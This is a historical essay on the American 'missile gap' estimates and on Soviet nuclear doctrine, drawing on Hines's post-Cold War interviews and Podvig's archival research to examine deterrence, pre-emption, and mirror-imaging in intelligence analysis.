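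That reasoning fails if the bases were disguised, as some intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command claimed. Kaplan describes briefings in which they suggested that the Soviet Union had hidden missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. If so, no photograph could be evidence against a large force. But a missile ready to fire needs supplies and a command post nearby, and Kaplan points out that the photographs showed neither around the suspect buildings.

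In August 1960 the first successful Corona reconnaissance satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. The resolution was low, but later missions improved it, and in the summer of 1961 they revealed missile bases under construction. Once analysts knew what a base looked like, they could rule out many suspected sites. In September they judged that they had good coverage of more than half the territory where missile bases were likely.

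Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, was spying for the CIA and the British. In the spring of 1961 he told them that the missile gap was a hoax, which supported the evidence from the photographs. The September estimate followed, and its forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 proved correct.

### Who gained from a high number

A large Soviet missile force was a good argument for a large American one, which the Air Force would build and command. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, and from 1960 they gave the lowest estimates of the Soviet force. These were the most accurate, but most officials dismissed them as attempts to shrink the Air Force's budget. Stoertz later gave the historian John Prados a kinder explanation for the low estimates, that the two older services were more mature. Kaplan called this "kind of nonsense". The CIA had an interest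 too, since it wanted to show that it could analyse military questions, which had previously been left to the services.

Budget interests explain how the services' estimates ranked better than they explain how large the estimates were. In February 1960 the Army and Navy had no reason to want a Soviet missile force, yet they expected 140 launchers, 35 times the real number. The head of Air Force intelligence also had an argument that did not depend on his budget. He thought Soviet leaders would not be content with a force that seemed just large enough to deter, because they would know their calculations might be wrong. He therefore expected them to aim for "decisive military superiority". American planners allowed for error in this way when they sized their own force, but Soviet leaders in 1960 were not doing so.

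Secrecy kept the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers in circulation. Air Force estimates leaked to the press, and Eisenhower could not rebut them without revealing the U-2. From 1959, RAND's analysts received estimates only from the Air Force. They tested their conclusions against figures of 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, which they thought were cautiously low, because they didn't know that some agencies were predicting 50.

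Senator John Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 campaign for president. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, briefed him on Soviet missiles that July, so he knew the official view, which was still that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers within a year. Kennedy preferred the Air Force's higher figures, but even the CIA's would not have shown him that the gap was imaginary.

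### A few missiles and a belief in many

Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, announced that his country had organised mass production of intercontinental missiles. CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact that June. Khrushchev also boasted that Soviet factories turned out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than Americans' belief in Soviet power.

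On this view, four missiles were enough if American leaders believed the Soviet Union had 200, because four would restrain them just as well and cost far less. Khrushchev still seems to have wanted a large force eventually. In late 1960 he told officials of allied communist governments that 300 missiles were enough to "destroy" the United States and 200 were enough for Europe. American analysts could not tell whether he meant missiles owned or missiles that reached their targets.

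The bluff also gave Khrushchev time to build missiles. The historian Timothy Naftali, who has studied Soviet leadership records, said at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library that Khrushchev decided in late 1959 to spend less on the armed forces and more on consumers. He cut conventional forces and shifted military spending to missiles that would not be ready for years. Naftali concludes that Soviet leaders feared an American attack and were not seeking the ability to disarm the United States.

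Khrushchev did have weapons that threatened the West. American analysts estimated in September 1961 that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. It also had bombers and submarine-launched missiles that could strike the United States. Khrushchev's boasting made this limited threat to American territory look much larger.

Khrushchev's bluff also gave the United States a reason to build more weapons. American officials who believed the Soviets had hundreds of missiles saw a threat to their bombers, and Naftali argues that Khrushchev did not realize he was encouraging them to make the balance worse for him. Because he was also using his supposed strength to demand concessions over Berlin, Americans had little reason to see his boasts as a weaker state's defensive bluff. The bluff could last only as long as the Soviet Union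 could keep its territory hidden.

### The British estimates

British analysts saw much the same raw intelligence as the Americans but came closer to the true number of Soviet intercontinental missiles. They did much worse on medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which they misjudged for most of the period. American estimates were much better for these shorter-range missiles than for intercontinental ones. When satellite photographs confirmed the large Soviet medium-range force in 1961, the American agencies hardly had to change their estimate of it.

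Since the evidence was so similar, the estimates differed mainly because analysts in each country brought different assumptions to it, along with some conservatism in both intelligence services. Too little information therefore cannot fully explain the missile gap, because the British reached a lower number despite the same gaps in the evidence. But the British method was not better in general. It did poorly on shorter-range missiles because its assumptions fitted the long-range programme, which the Soviet Union had held back, and the Soviet Union had pursued the shorter-range missiles in earnest.

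### American forces after the correction

Kaplan says that by about March 1961, senior officials in the new Kennedy administration understood that any missile gap favoured the United States. They still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. According to the history website Weapons and Warfare, Carl Kaysen asked in 1961 whether the exaggerated estimates had made the planned force too large, and whether that force might influence a future Soviet build-up. A meeting that November still set the number at 1,200, which McNamara later reduced. Kennedy also asked McNamara why the country had to buy so many. Naftali says the reason was political, as nobody wanted to risk a new Soviet programme leaving the United States behind four years later.

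The false estimates probably affected the American build-up, but mostly before 1961. Alarm after Sputnik had led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and Kennedy inherited them. The estimates do not directly explain why he kept the missile force so large, because by then he and McNamara knew the estimates were wrong.

### The disclosure of October 1961

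On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, said publicly that the United States knew it was ahead of the Soviet Union. President Kennedy and his brother Robert had a private channel to Khrushchev, but Naftali found no sign that anyone in the administration had suggested using it to deliver the message quietly.

Naftali argues that the speech changed Khrushchev's behaviour. Records of the Soviet leadership's meetings show that Khrushchev expected the Americans to start exploiting their military strength for political gain, as he had done with his imaginary missiles. He could no longer frighten them with those, so he would do it by applying pressure around the world. In Naftali's view, this led to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. His account is plausible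 because the Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, but hundreds of shorter-range ones that could reach many American cities from Cuba.

The evidence that the speech itself was decisive is weaker. The columnist Joseph Alsop had reported the revised estimate in the *Washington Post* on 25 September, almost four weeks earlier. Prados adds that William Whalen, an American colonel working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was passing the secret estimates to Moscow, so Khrushchev may not have needed a speech to learn that his bluff had failed. Khrushchev also had a reason to send missiles to Cuba that was unrelated to the missile gap. American-backed Cuban exiles had invaded the island in April 1961, and he wanted to prevent another attempt.

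Historians also disagree about why the Soviet Union built up its missile force later in the 1960s. Kaplan thinks the 1,000 American missiles may have spurred the Soviet Union to match them, but he acknowledges that others believe it would have built its missiles anyway. Some evidence supports the second view. Soviet engineers had been working on smaller missiles since about 1958, and Penkovsky warned in May 1961, months before Gilpatric's speech, that the Soviet Union would eventually have many. This shows that Soviet leaders already wanted more than a handful of missiles, but not that they had decided to build as many as they did.

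In the 1960s American analysts made the opposite mistake, tending to predict too few Soviet missiles, particularly for dates several years ahead. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* attributes this to their failure to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force.

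## What Soviet leaders accepted and rejected in assured destruction

Soviet leaders accepted parts of the American idea of assured destruction but never adopted all of it. Once both superpowers had large missile forces, Americans often used the idea to make three claims at once: that the prospect of retaliation deters an attack, that each country could devastate the other whichever struck first, and that both governments should accept or even preserve this mutual vulnerability, for example by agreeing not to defend their cities against missiles.

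A government can believe some of these claims without the others. A Soviet general may be sure that fear of retaliation restrains Washington and know that Washington could destroy Moscow, yet still want shelters, missile defences and a plan to hit American missiles before launch. Milne describes this as a choice between two long-term policies. A government that expects mutual vulnerability to last can limit itself to forces for retaliation, while one that hopes to escape it will seek first-strike weapons or ways to limit damage to itself.

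By about 1970 most Soviet leaders seem to have believed that retaliation deters, and they largely recognised that both countries were vulnerable. But they did not agree that they should accept this vulnerability, let alone preserve it.

### Sokolovsky's book and the argument at Glassboro

Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, a former Chief of the Soviet General Staff, edited *Military Strategy* (1962), then the fullest public account of Soviet military thinking. The book predicted that a world war would be fought with nuclear missiles and that its opening phase might decide the outcome. It called for Soviet forces to break up a surprise attack by striking the enemy's nuclear weapons in time. Air defence, missile defence and civil defence would protect the country from whatever got through.

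The book is about how to fight, and governments prepare for wars they hope to prevent, so it is poor evidence of whether Soviet leaders believed that retaliation deters. It is better evidence that senior officers saw protecting Soviet territory as an ordinary military duty, which ruled out leaving cities exposed on purpose.

In June 1967 Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, met President Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey. The Soviet Union was building missile defences around Moscow, and McNamara warned Kosygin at the meeting that the United States would respond with more offensive missiles, so that enough would still get through. In the formula McNamara's planners used, a defence that stopped half the arriving warheads would double the force required. McNamara later recalled that Kosygin went red in the face and replied that defence was moral and offence was immoral.

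Kosygin objected to the idea that protecting Soviet citizens could be a provocation, but he did not deny that retaliation deters. McNamara's warning made sense only if the United States treated its ability to destroy Soviet cities as a fixed requirement, and Kosygin had no reason to help it meet that requirement. McNamara's government did not fully follow his argument either, because three months later he announced a limited American missile defence directed at China.

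Although Kosygin supported defence, Soviet witnesses remembered him as a strong opponent of pre-emption, or attacking an enemy who seems about to attack (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). He forbade officials even to discuss it.

### The interviews after the Cold War

In the early 1990s, Soviet defence archives for the years after 1963 were still almost entirely closed. John Hines, a former American army officer who had analysed Soviet forces for the U.S. government, went to Moscow to question the people who had worked there. In *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines (1995) compared their answers with what American analysts had believed at the time.

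Between 1990 and 1994, Hines spoke to about twenty former Soviet officials. They included General Staff officers, missile designers, analysts who had modelled nuclear war, staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and members of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. The most senior was Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, Chief of the General Staff from 1984 to 1988. Hines relied most on General Andrian Danilevich, who had served on the General Staff for 26 years and directed its three-volume work on strategy. None of these men had sat in the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, so they could describe its members' beliefs only as outsiders.

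Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) collected the interview records for the Pentagon in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, and they acknowledge that the quality varies. Some records are transcripts of tapes, and others are notes or summaries the interviewer wrote from memory. Many interviewees disliked tape recorders, and some would not meet a foreigner alone at first. Hines tried to ask each man the same questions separately, and he went back to the best informed several times.

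These precautions could not correct for failing memories or old loyalties. The officers and the industrialists had spent years arguing over weapons, and each group had a motive to blame the other for the size of the arsenal. Most were also speaking after their side had lost the Cold War, when it was more comfortable to describe themselves as having been cautious than aggressive.

Their conflicting accounts of Dead Hand show a weakness in such testimony. Leaders could switch on this system in a crisis, and it would then launch missiles automatically if sensors detected nuclear explosions. Two interviewees told Hines that the Soviet Union had deployed it. A third, who said he had helped design it, insisted that Akhromeev had rejected it, and Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had abandoned it as too dangerous. They agreed, however, that it was meant to address the risk that an American attack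 might kill the leaders before they could order retaliation.

Hines also learned to distinguish the official line from what officials actually knew. He asked Vitalii Kataev, a long-serving adviser in the Central Committee's defence industry department, how the leadership would have answered a strike by three American missiles on remote military targets. Kataev first repeated the party's position that even one warhead would bring a full response. When Hines asked him to think of the five men who would have had to decide, Kataev paused for a long time and said, "I just don't know."

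### Deterrence without a stopping point

Soviet officers rarely used the word "deterrence" for their own policy. General Vladimir Dvorkin, of the Strategic Rocket Forces' research institute, told Hines that they called the American policy "deterrence through terror" and used the phrase "not to allow" for their own. They would not allow the United States to believe that it could strike the Soviet Union without devastating retaliation, or to feel strong enough to impose its will in Europe or take risks in the Third World. They believed in deterrence, but they expected their forces to do more than prevent an attack on the homeland.

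According to Akhromeev, deterrence became mutual in the late 1960s. In 1962, he said, the Soviet Union could not have responded massively to an American attack. Once it could, neither side could win a nuclear war. The missile industry's main research institute also concluded that the Soviet Union could not win, whether it struck first or second. Its director, Yuri Mozzhorin, presented the calculations to a Defence Ministry council in June 1968.

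Danilevich agreed that each side could do unacceptable damage to the other, but he called mutual assured destruction a theoretical conclusion because nobody could guarantee that a damaged force would be able to retaliate. If arithmetic decided wars, he said, the side with more weapons could count them and ask the other to surrender.

He insisted that the Soviet Union never saw vulnerability as desirable. Vitalii Tsygichko, who had modelled nuclear war for military intelligence, said that strategists never considered whether to accept mutual assured destruction. They also expected the nuclear balance to keep changing. By Soviet estimates, better accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s, so a second-strike force that was secure at one point might later become vulnerable.

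Two witnesses seem to disagree about whether Soviet leaders accepted deterrence. Mozzhorin said that they adopted the principle in 1969. General Igor Illarionov, an aide to the party's defence industry chief, denied that they had any formal concept of deterrence. He argued that if they had accepted that a smaller number of survivable missiles was enough, they would have had to cut their force radically, and they did not.

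The two statements are compatible. Mozzhorin described the belief that assured retaliation would restrain the United States. Illarionov described how McNamara's planners had gone further and derived from that belief a limit on the number of weapons needed. Soviet leaders could agree that retaliation deters without asking how much would be enough.

### The "small civil war"

Soviet officials reached even this limited agreement only after a dispute. From the late 1960s to the early 1970s, they argued over whether to keep building vulnerable missiles, useful mainly for striking first, or to pay for missiles that could survive an attack. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes this dispute, which became known as the "small civil war".

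Marshal Andrei Grechko, Minister of Defence from 1967 to 1976, wanted large numbers of missiles and preferred to use them before American missiles arrived. He reportedly said that he did not want to wait to be hit on the head. He had fought in the Second World War and thought that a policy of waiting to retaliate would invite a repeat of the German surprise attack of 1941.

His preference had a technical basis. According to Danilevich, crews in the 1960s needed five or six hours to fuel a missile and another two or three to attach its warhead. An American attack would have arrived long before they finished. Most Soviet silos could withstand a blast pressure of only about 28 pounds per square inch (psi), a tenth of what American Minuteman silos could withstand. Between 1964 and 1966, Soviet engineers simulated nuclear ground bursts with conventional explosives and found that, in some kinds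 of ground, a burst a kilometre away could push a whole silo three metres out of the earth.

Protecting launchers also took money that could have built more of them. At a meeting in 1966, a deputy defence minister argued that the money for stronger silos would buy 72 more launchers. Mozzhorin asked why they should stop there, when they could build even more out of wood. He meant that a launcher that would not survive an attack added to a first strike but hardly at all to retaliation.

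Mstislav Keldysh, a mathematician and the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was the leading advocate of nuclear forces that could survive an attack. He had no power base in the military, but Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, relied on his judgement in technical matters. Keldysh thought the Soviet Union could not hope to destroy the enemy in a single blow. He wanted it to use its technology to guarantee retaliation, because he believed nothing else would deter the United States from using its missiles first.

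The two sides met in July 1969, when Brezhnev called 50 to 60 officials to an expanded session of the Defense Council, the state's senior body for military decisions, above Yalta to choose between two new missiles. Mikhail Yangel's SS-17 carried four warheads and was better protected. Vladimir Chelomei's SS-19 carried six, and he evidently thought that protection against a nuclear blast was not worth its cost. Grechko and most of the officers favoured the SS-19. Keldysh and Dmitri Ustinov, the party's defence industry chief, favoured the SS-17. Keldysh told the meeting that they were really choosing between a first strike and retaliation.

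Illarionov, who took notes, remembered Brezhnev angrily asking Ustinov and Grechko why they had not settled the matter beforehand. Brezhnev put both missiles into production because he did not want to quarrel with either man. Keldysh and Ustinov then drafted requirements for strategic missiles that made retaliation the objective. Illarionov called these requirements practically a military doctrine. When an official brought the decision to Grechko's country house for his signature, Grechko left by the back door and stayed away for several hours, but he eventually signed it.

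Keldysh won the argument about doctrine, but this did not reduce the number of missiles. The officers who had to apply the decision planned to retaliate with a "retaliatory-meeting strike", launching Soviet missiles while American warheads were still arriving rather than after the whole attack had landed. Hines sometimes equates this with launch on warning, before any warhead has exploded, and sometimes with launch under attack. Either would save missiles that might otherwise be destroyed in their silos, but would leave leaders only minutes to decide.

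### A slow change of forces

The Soviet Union could not carry out the 1969 decision quickly. Hines gives different dates for when it could reliably launch under attack, ranging from the mid-1970s to 1979. The option may not have entered its formal plans until 1981. Early-warning satellites began limited operation in 1978 and became fully operational in 1982.

Mobile missiles, which an enemy would have to find before attacking, took longer still. Grechko had stopped an early programme in 1968, perhaps partly because of a disastrous test explosion that year. Engineers began work on another missile in 1969, and planners hoped to deploy about 260, but the design proved unsatisfactory. The road-mobile Topol entered service in 1985, sixteen years after the Yalta meeting.

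The silos tell a similar story. Podvig found the following figures in Soviet papers now held at Stanford University.

| Blast pressure the silo could withstand | Silos in 1979 | Silos in 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 psi | 334 | 424 |
| 900 psi | 284 | 284 |
| 450 psi | 200 | 110 |
| 150 psi or less | 580 | 560 |
| Total | 1,398 | 1,378 |

About 40 percent of the silos were still weak in 1985. American intelligence had estimated that Soviet silos could withstand 5,000 psi, and some estimates were several times higher. The table also conflicts with the interviews, in which Dvorkin told Hines that some missile facilities of the 1970s could withstand the equivalent of about 5,700 psi. He may have been thinking of command posts, but with a gap this large, the table is more reliable than his memory.

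The idea of pre-emption also persisted after the decision. Danilevich said the Soviet Union had renounced it by 1980, but Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of Mozzhorin's institute, said the General Staff never really accepted a purely retaliatory strike. In the early 1980s Ustinov, by then Minister of Defence, asked Dvorkin's institute to model an attack on American silos with low-flying missiles. The institute found that the attack would not work well and advised against it.

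General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for Akhromeev, described similar plans for Europe. Hines and colleagues record that he expected Soviet forces to attack NATO's nuclear weapons with their own if they saw NATO preparing to launch.

These plans do not show that Soviet leaders doubted that retaliation could deter. Officers who fear that their own forces will not survive have a reason to plan for pre-emption even if they dread the war that would follow. The United States also had a pre-emptive option, which its war plan for the early 1960s defined as launching on unequivocal warning of an impending attack, according to a document that Burr and Savranskaya describe.

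### Brezhnev and the button

In 1972 the General Staff showed Brezhnev, Kosygin and Grechko what an American first strike might do. Danilevich, who was there, told Hines that the simulated attack killed 80 million Soviet citizens, shattered the ground forces and destroyed 85 percent of the country's industry. About a third of the population would have died, well above the fifth to a quarter that McNamara had thought enough to deter the Soviet Union.

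The officers then gave Brezhnev a button and asked him to order the retaliation. Danilevich remembered him as pale and sweating, with a trembling hand. Brezhnev asked Grechko several times whether this was definitely an exercise. According to Danilevich, the political leadership did not take part in another nuclear exercise before he left the General Staff in 1990.

The story rests mainly on the memory of one man, who told it twenty years later. If it is accurate, it is strong evidence that Brezhnev understood what nuclear war would mean for his country. It is weaker evidence of how much destruction was enough to deter him, because he was reacting to 80 million deaths and no record shows how he would have reacted to eight million. He was afraid to press the button even after a simulated attack, so he might also have hesitated to retaliate after a real one.

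Danilevich said that the General Staff never circulated the study and that later models contained assumptions that lowered the estimated damage, such as a share of warheads failing to explode. Tsygichko explained that, for ideological reasons, the state had to maintain that socialism could win a nuclear war. Junior officers and foreign readers therefore kept hearing that victory was possible after the leaders had seen calculations showing it would be meaningless.

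### How many missiles could still be launched

The most important figure for a retaliatory force was the share of its missiles it could still launch after an attack. Aleksei Kalashnikov, a former head of the Strategic Rocket Forces' science committee, gave Hines's project three estimates of that share for the Soviet Union after a full American attack. He calculated 2 percent himself, while Mozzhorin's institute had estimated 6 percent and the Strategic Rocket Forces' institute 10 percent.

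The table shows how many missiles a country would need at each of these rates in order to launch 400.

| Survival fraction | Source of the figure | Missiles needed to launch 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Kalashnikov | 20,000 |
| 6% | Missile industry's institute | about 6,700 |
| 10% | Strategic Rocket Forces' institute | 4,000 |
| 50% | Assumed for comparison | 800 |

This is an illustration, not a Soviet plan. No Soviet document or witness cited here gives 400 missiles as a goal, and many Soviet missiles came to carry several warheads. The Soviet Union also had far fewer land-based intercontinental missiles than most of these totals. If 2 percent of its 1,398 silos in 1979 had survived, it would have had 28 missiles left to launch. If 10 percent had survived, it would have had 140.

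Kalashnikov, who reported the estimates in April 1993, also did not say when he or the institutes had made them, so they cannot show what the men at Yalta believed in 1969. He added that the improvements had still not solved the problem by 1993.

The percentages are also ambiguous. Kalashnikov first spoke of 2 percent of all missiles, but then explained that two of every hundred surviving silos could launch. If he meant only surviving silos, and half survived, 1 percent of the whole force could launch and the illustrative requirement would double to 40,000.

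Podvig's archival figures suggest that in 1979 the Soviet Union could expect to have about 300 intercontinental missiles for retaliation, or 21 percent of the force. American analysts had estimated in 1978 that about 650 would survive. Podvig's percentage is much higher than Kalashnikov's 2 percent, probably because Podvig worked from the hardness of silos, while Kalashnikov was concerned mainly with whether an order would reach them.

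Kalashnikov called command and communications the Soviet "Achilles' heel". Only one military cable connected Moscow with the Far East. He counted eight fully protected command centres in the United States and none in the Soviet Union. General Makhmut Gareev, a former deputy chief of the General Staff, thought missile submarines had the same weakness, since an attack would probably damage communications with them.

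Building more missiles is a very inefficient remedy when communications are the weak point. Raising the survival fraction from 2 to 10 percent has the same effect as building five times as many. Soviet engineers also worked on the communications problem, developing command missiles that would launch from specially protected silos and broadcast launch orders to the surviving force. Hines concludes that the Soviet Union very probably deployed them by the middle or late 1970s.

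A low survival fraction also makes it tempting to fire early. A country that would need 20,000 missiles to launch 400 after an attack needs only 400 working missiles if it launches before the attack arrives. Soviet officers could therefore favour pre-emption because they doubted they could retaliate effectively after an attack, even if they had no hope of victory.

### Garthoff, Pipes and the later evidence

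In "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War", published in 1977, the Harvard historian Richard Pipes argued that Soviet leaders did not see nuclear war as mutual suicide and expected the better prepared country to survive as a working society. He drew on Soviet military writing, which stressed pre-emption, large forces, attacks on the enemy's weapons and defence of the homeland. The year before, Pipes had led Team B, a panel of outside experts who wrote a rival American estimate of Soviet aims. The panel accused intelligence analysts of mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did.

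Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat who had taken part in the arms control talks, disagreed with Pipes in print. He argued that Soviet political and military leaders had accepted mutual deterrence and considered a balance based on it basically stable. His sources included the restricted General Staff journal *Military Thought* and conversations with Soviet diplomats during the talks.

Each man had good evidence from a different part of the Soviet state. Officers wrote about how to win because that was their job and because ideology required it. Diplomats spoke to Americans about stability, and Hines notes that they, unlike the military, used the Russian word for deterrence to describe Soviet policy. Neither body of evidence could show which views prevailed when Brezhnev had to decide.

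Hines's interviews support Garthoff on most points. Soviet leaders feared nuclear war, believed that retaliation deters and had no real confidence in surviving. Pipes was wrong to think they expected victory. Hines thinks those who held this view gave too much weight to men like Grechko, who were influential but did not win the argument over doctrine. Some analysts also quoted statements from the 1950s and 1960s as if they still applied in the 1980s.

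But Hines disagrees with Garthoff about whether Soviet leaders accepted vulnerability. Hines's witnesses described leaders who wanted superiority, kept investing in shelters and never regarded the balance as stable. Harold Brown, Secretary of Defense from 1977 to 1981, had similarly believed that Soviet leaders accepted mutual deterrence but would not give up trying to limit the damage of a war.

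Podvig used missile records to examine whether Soviet leaders had the plans and forces to win a nuclear war. American intelligence believed that the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets about half the time. Soviet planners put the distance at 350 to 400 metres, which was not accurate enough to destroy most Minuteman silos. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force was barely as capable of destroying silos in 1991 as American analysts had believed it to be ten years earlier. He concludes that Soviet leaders had no plan for winning a nuclear war and lacked the forces to do it.

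Podvig's evidence about Soviet priorities is more persuasive than the lack of capability, since engineers may have failed to build what their leaders wanted. The Soviet Union spent heavily to help its missiles work after a nuclear attack, including on tests of how well their electronics would withstand radiation. Over the same years, it developed a guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy but did not deploy it. A government seeking a disarming first strike would be unlikely to make that choice.

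However, his evidence is less independent of the interviews than it looks, because most of the documents come from the papers of Kataev, the same adviser who spoke to Hines. They include copies of official records, which do not depend on Kataev's memory, but he chose which papers to keep.

### What the missile defence treaty shows

In May 1972 Brezhnev and President Richard Nixon signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defences. It allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, one to protect the capital and one to protect a field of missile silos. In 1974 the two governments reduced the limit to one site each, and the Soviet Union kept the defences around Moscow.

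Kosygin angrily defended missile defenses at Glassboro in 1967, but Soviet policy had clearly changed by the time Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in 1972. He agreed to leave nearly every Soviet city open to American missiles, as one would expect if Soviet leaders accepted mutual vulnerability. The treaty is the best single piece of evidence for Garthoff's view that they did.

It is also what one would expect from a government that disliked vulnerability but had no workable defence. Georgii Kornienko, a former deputy foreign minister, credited the scientific adviser Keldysh with stopping Soviet plans to compete with the United States in large-scale missile defence. Keldysh considered the arms race wasteful and unrealistic, and by Kornienko's account Brezhnev accepted whatever Keldysh said on such subjects.

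Soviet leaders had another reason to sign the treaty, which did not depend on accepting their own vulnerability. If only a small part of their force could launch after an attack, even a modest American defence might have stopped much of it. The treaty kept American cities vulnerable to Soviet retaliation. It placed no limits on shelters, missile accuracy or plans for pre-emption, so Soviet leaders could sign it and still look for other ways to limit the damage of a war.

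Marshal Akhromeev returned to the subject in his interview with Hines in February 1991. The United States was then working on the Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Ronald Reagan had begun in 1983 in the hope of defending the whole country against missiles. Akhromeev said that a side which became invulnerable would press its advantage. He thought the Soviet Union could find cheap ways to counter the defences, but that the result would be less stable. McNamara had given Kosygin much the same warning in 1967. But Akhromeev was talking about an American defence, which he could oppose without wanting his own country to remain exposed.

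## How each side read the other through its own assumptions

Soviet officers who expected to be able to launch only a small part of their force after an American attack had reason to want a very large force. By the 1970s American analysts had a good count of the Soviet missiles, but they did not know how few of them Soviet planners expected to be able to launch after an attack. Many analysts compared the Soviet total with what the United States would need for retaliation, found it larger, and looked for a purpose more ambitious than retaliation to explain the difference.

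Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a rival reasons, values and measures things as the observer does. It is often harmless, and an analyst who knows little about a foreign government needs some starting assumption. It does the most damage when an observer sees that a rival has more force than the observer would need and concludes that the rival wants something other than deterrence. That conclusion follows only if a rival seeking just to deter would need about as much force as the observer would.

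### How one wrong number changes the inference

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows where the error enters. Suppose an observer starts with a 20 percent belief that a rival is aggressive and an 80 percent belief that it is defensive. The rival then builds a large force. The observer thinks that an aggressive government would do so 90 percent of the time. He thinks a defensive one would do so only 30 percent of the time, because in its place he would be content with less. His belief that the rival is aggressive should then be:

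**(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 ÷ 0.42 = 43 percent**

Now suppose the rival doubts its missiles would survive an attack, so a defensive government would build a large force 80 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 0.18 ÷ 0.82, or 22 percent, so the observer should hardly change his mind. His starting belief and his view of aggressive governments are the same in both calculations, so the results differ only because of his guess about how a defensive rival behaves.

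The error grows if he repeats it with each new weapons programme.

| Large programmes observed | Belief in aggression if a defensive rival would build each one 30% of the time | Belief in aggression if a defensive rival would build each one 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 43% | 22% |
| 2 | 69% | 24% |
| 3 | 87% | 26% |

Counting each programme in the table as independent evidence gives the programmes too much weight. A government that doubts it would survive an attack may strengthen its silos, add warheads and build shelters for the same reason, so an observer learns less from the third programme than from the first.

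In 1977, American intelligence agencies observed that Soviet programmes had not slowed, even though the Soviet Union by then had an acknowledged deterrent and rough equality with the United States. Podvig finds that the agencies based their view of Soviet intentions largely on the scale of the build-up.

### Two definitions of a destroyed missile

American and Soviet planners disagreed about what counted as destroying a missile in its silo. Soviet planners counted a missile as destroyed if its crew could not launch it within the prescribed time, a matter of hours, so a jammed door, a ruptured fuel system or a disturbed guidance system was enough. American planners wanted permanent damage that a satellite could photograph, which in practice meant demolishing the silo door. Hines traces a long misunderstanding on both sides to this difference.

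Air bursts were best for demolishing silo doors, so the United States planned to use them. Ground bursts were much better at shaking a missile out of working order. Vitalii Tsygichko, who took part in the Soviet silo tests of the 1960s, calculated that an air burst was only 15 to 25 percent as effective as a ground burst of the same yield at the same distance. By the Soviet definition of a disabled silo, one warhead would typically disable two silos if they stood less than two kilometres apart. Tsygichko helped brief the General Staff on these results in 1966.

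The General Staff assumed that American scientists had done similar experiments and reached the same conclusion. Soviet satellites then photographed the American silos, which had fairly little overhead cover and stood close to one another and to their launch control centres. Soviet officers reasoned that a country that understood ground bursts would not build silos like that if it meant to wait for an attack. They concluded that American land-based missiles were first-strike weapons and called them that in internal documents for the next two decades.

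The Soviets had overlooked two other explanations for the silos. American planners did not rate ground bursts as highly as the Soviets did, and they could retaliate from submarines even if they lost most of their silos. But the Soviets also had other evidence, according to Viktor Surikov, the missile institute's former deputy director. He told Hines that Soviet intelligence had obtained information about the American war plan indicating that the United States would launch as soon as it had warning of an attack. The plan did include a pre-emptive option, so the Soviet suspicion was partly right even though the reasoning from the silos was poor.

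The Americans made a matching mistake. They assumed that Soviet planners also thought in terms of air bursts, so they did not see how vulnerable Soviet officers believed their own silos to be. By the mid-1970s Soviet engineers had cut the time needed to launch a missile from 20 or 30 minutes to about one. Most American observers took this as preparation for a pre-emptive strike. Hines concludes that the purpose was to launch the missiles before incoming American warheads arrived. A one-minute launch time would be useful for either purpose, so observers could not have told from it alone which one the Soviets intended.

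### Translators, generals and professors

Each side also read the other's ideas in translation. According to Hines, Soviet political translators rendered "deterrence" as *ustrashenie* (frightening) when the policy was American and as *sderzhivanie* (restraint) when it was Soviet. So when an American speaker tried to reassure Moscow that the United States relied on deterrence, Soviet readers read that it relied on intimidation.

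Hines says the translators always used "frightening" for American policy and a gentler word for Soviet policy. "Always" is probably too strong, because General Dvorkin gave him a Soviet phrase for American policy that contained both words. "Frightening" was also a fair description of a threat to kill a quarter of the Soviet population. The translators distorted the comparison by using a gentler word when the Soviet Union made the same threat.

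Some American translators rendered *voina*, the ordinary Russian word for war, as "war-fighting". Colleagues who knew no Russian came to believe that "war-fighting" and "war-survival" were Soviet concepts, although neither term existed in Soviet usage.

Comparing different kinds of authors probably misled more people than differences in wording did. In the Soviet Union, generals wrote most of the published work on nuclear war. In the United States, political scientists and lawyers attracted the most attention, and they wrote about how to prevent nuclear war. Analysts who compared the two literatures naturally found that Soviet authors cared about fighting and American authors about deterrence.

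It would have been fairer to compare the Soviet generals with the American officers who planned nuclear strikes, but those officers worked in secret. Burr and Savranskaya describe SIOP-62, the first integrated American war plan. It listed 1,043 aiming points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union, and offered 16 options depending on how much warning the United States received. A Soviet analyst who had read only that document might have concluded that Americans thought only about fighting.

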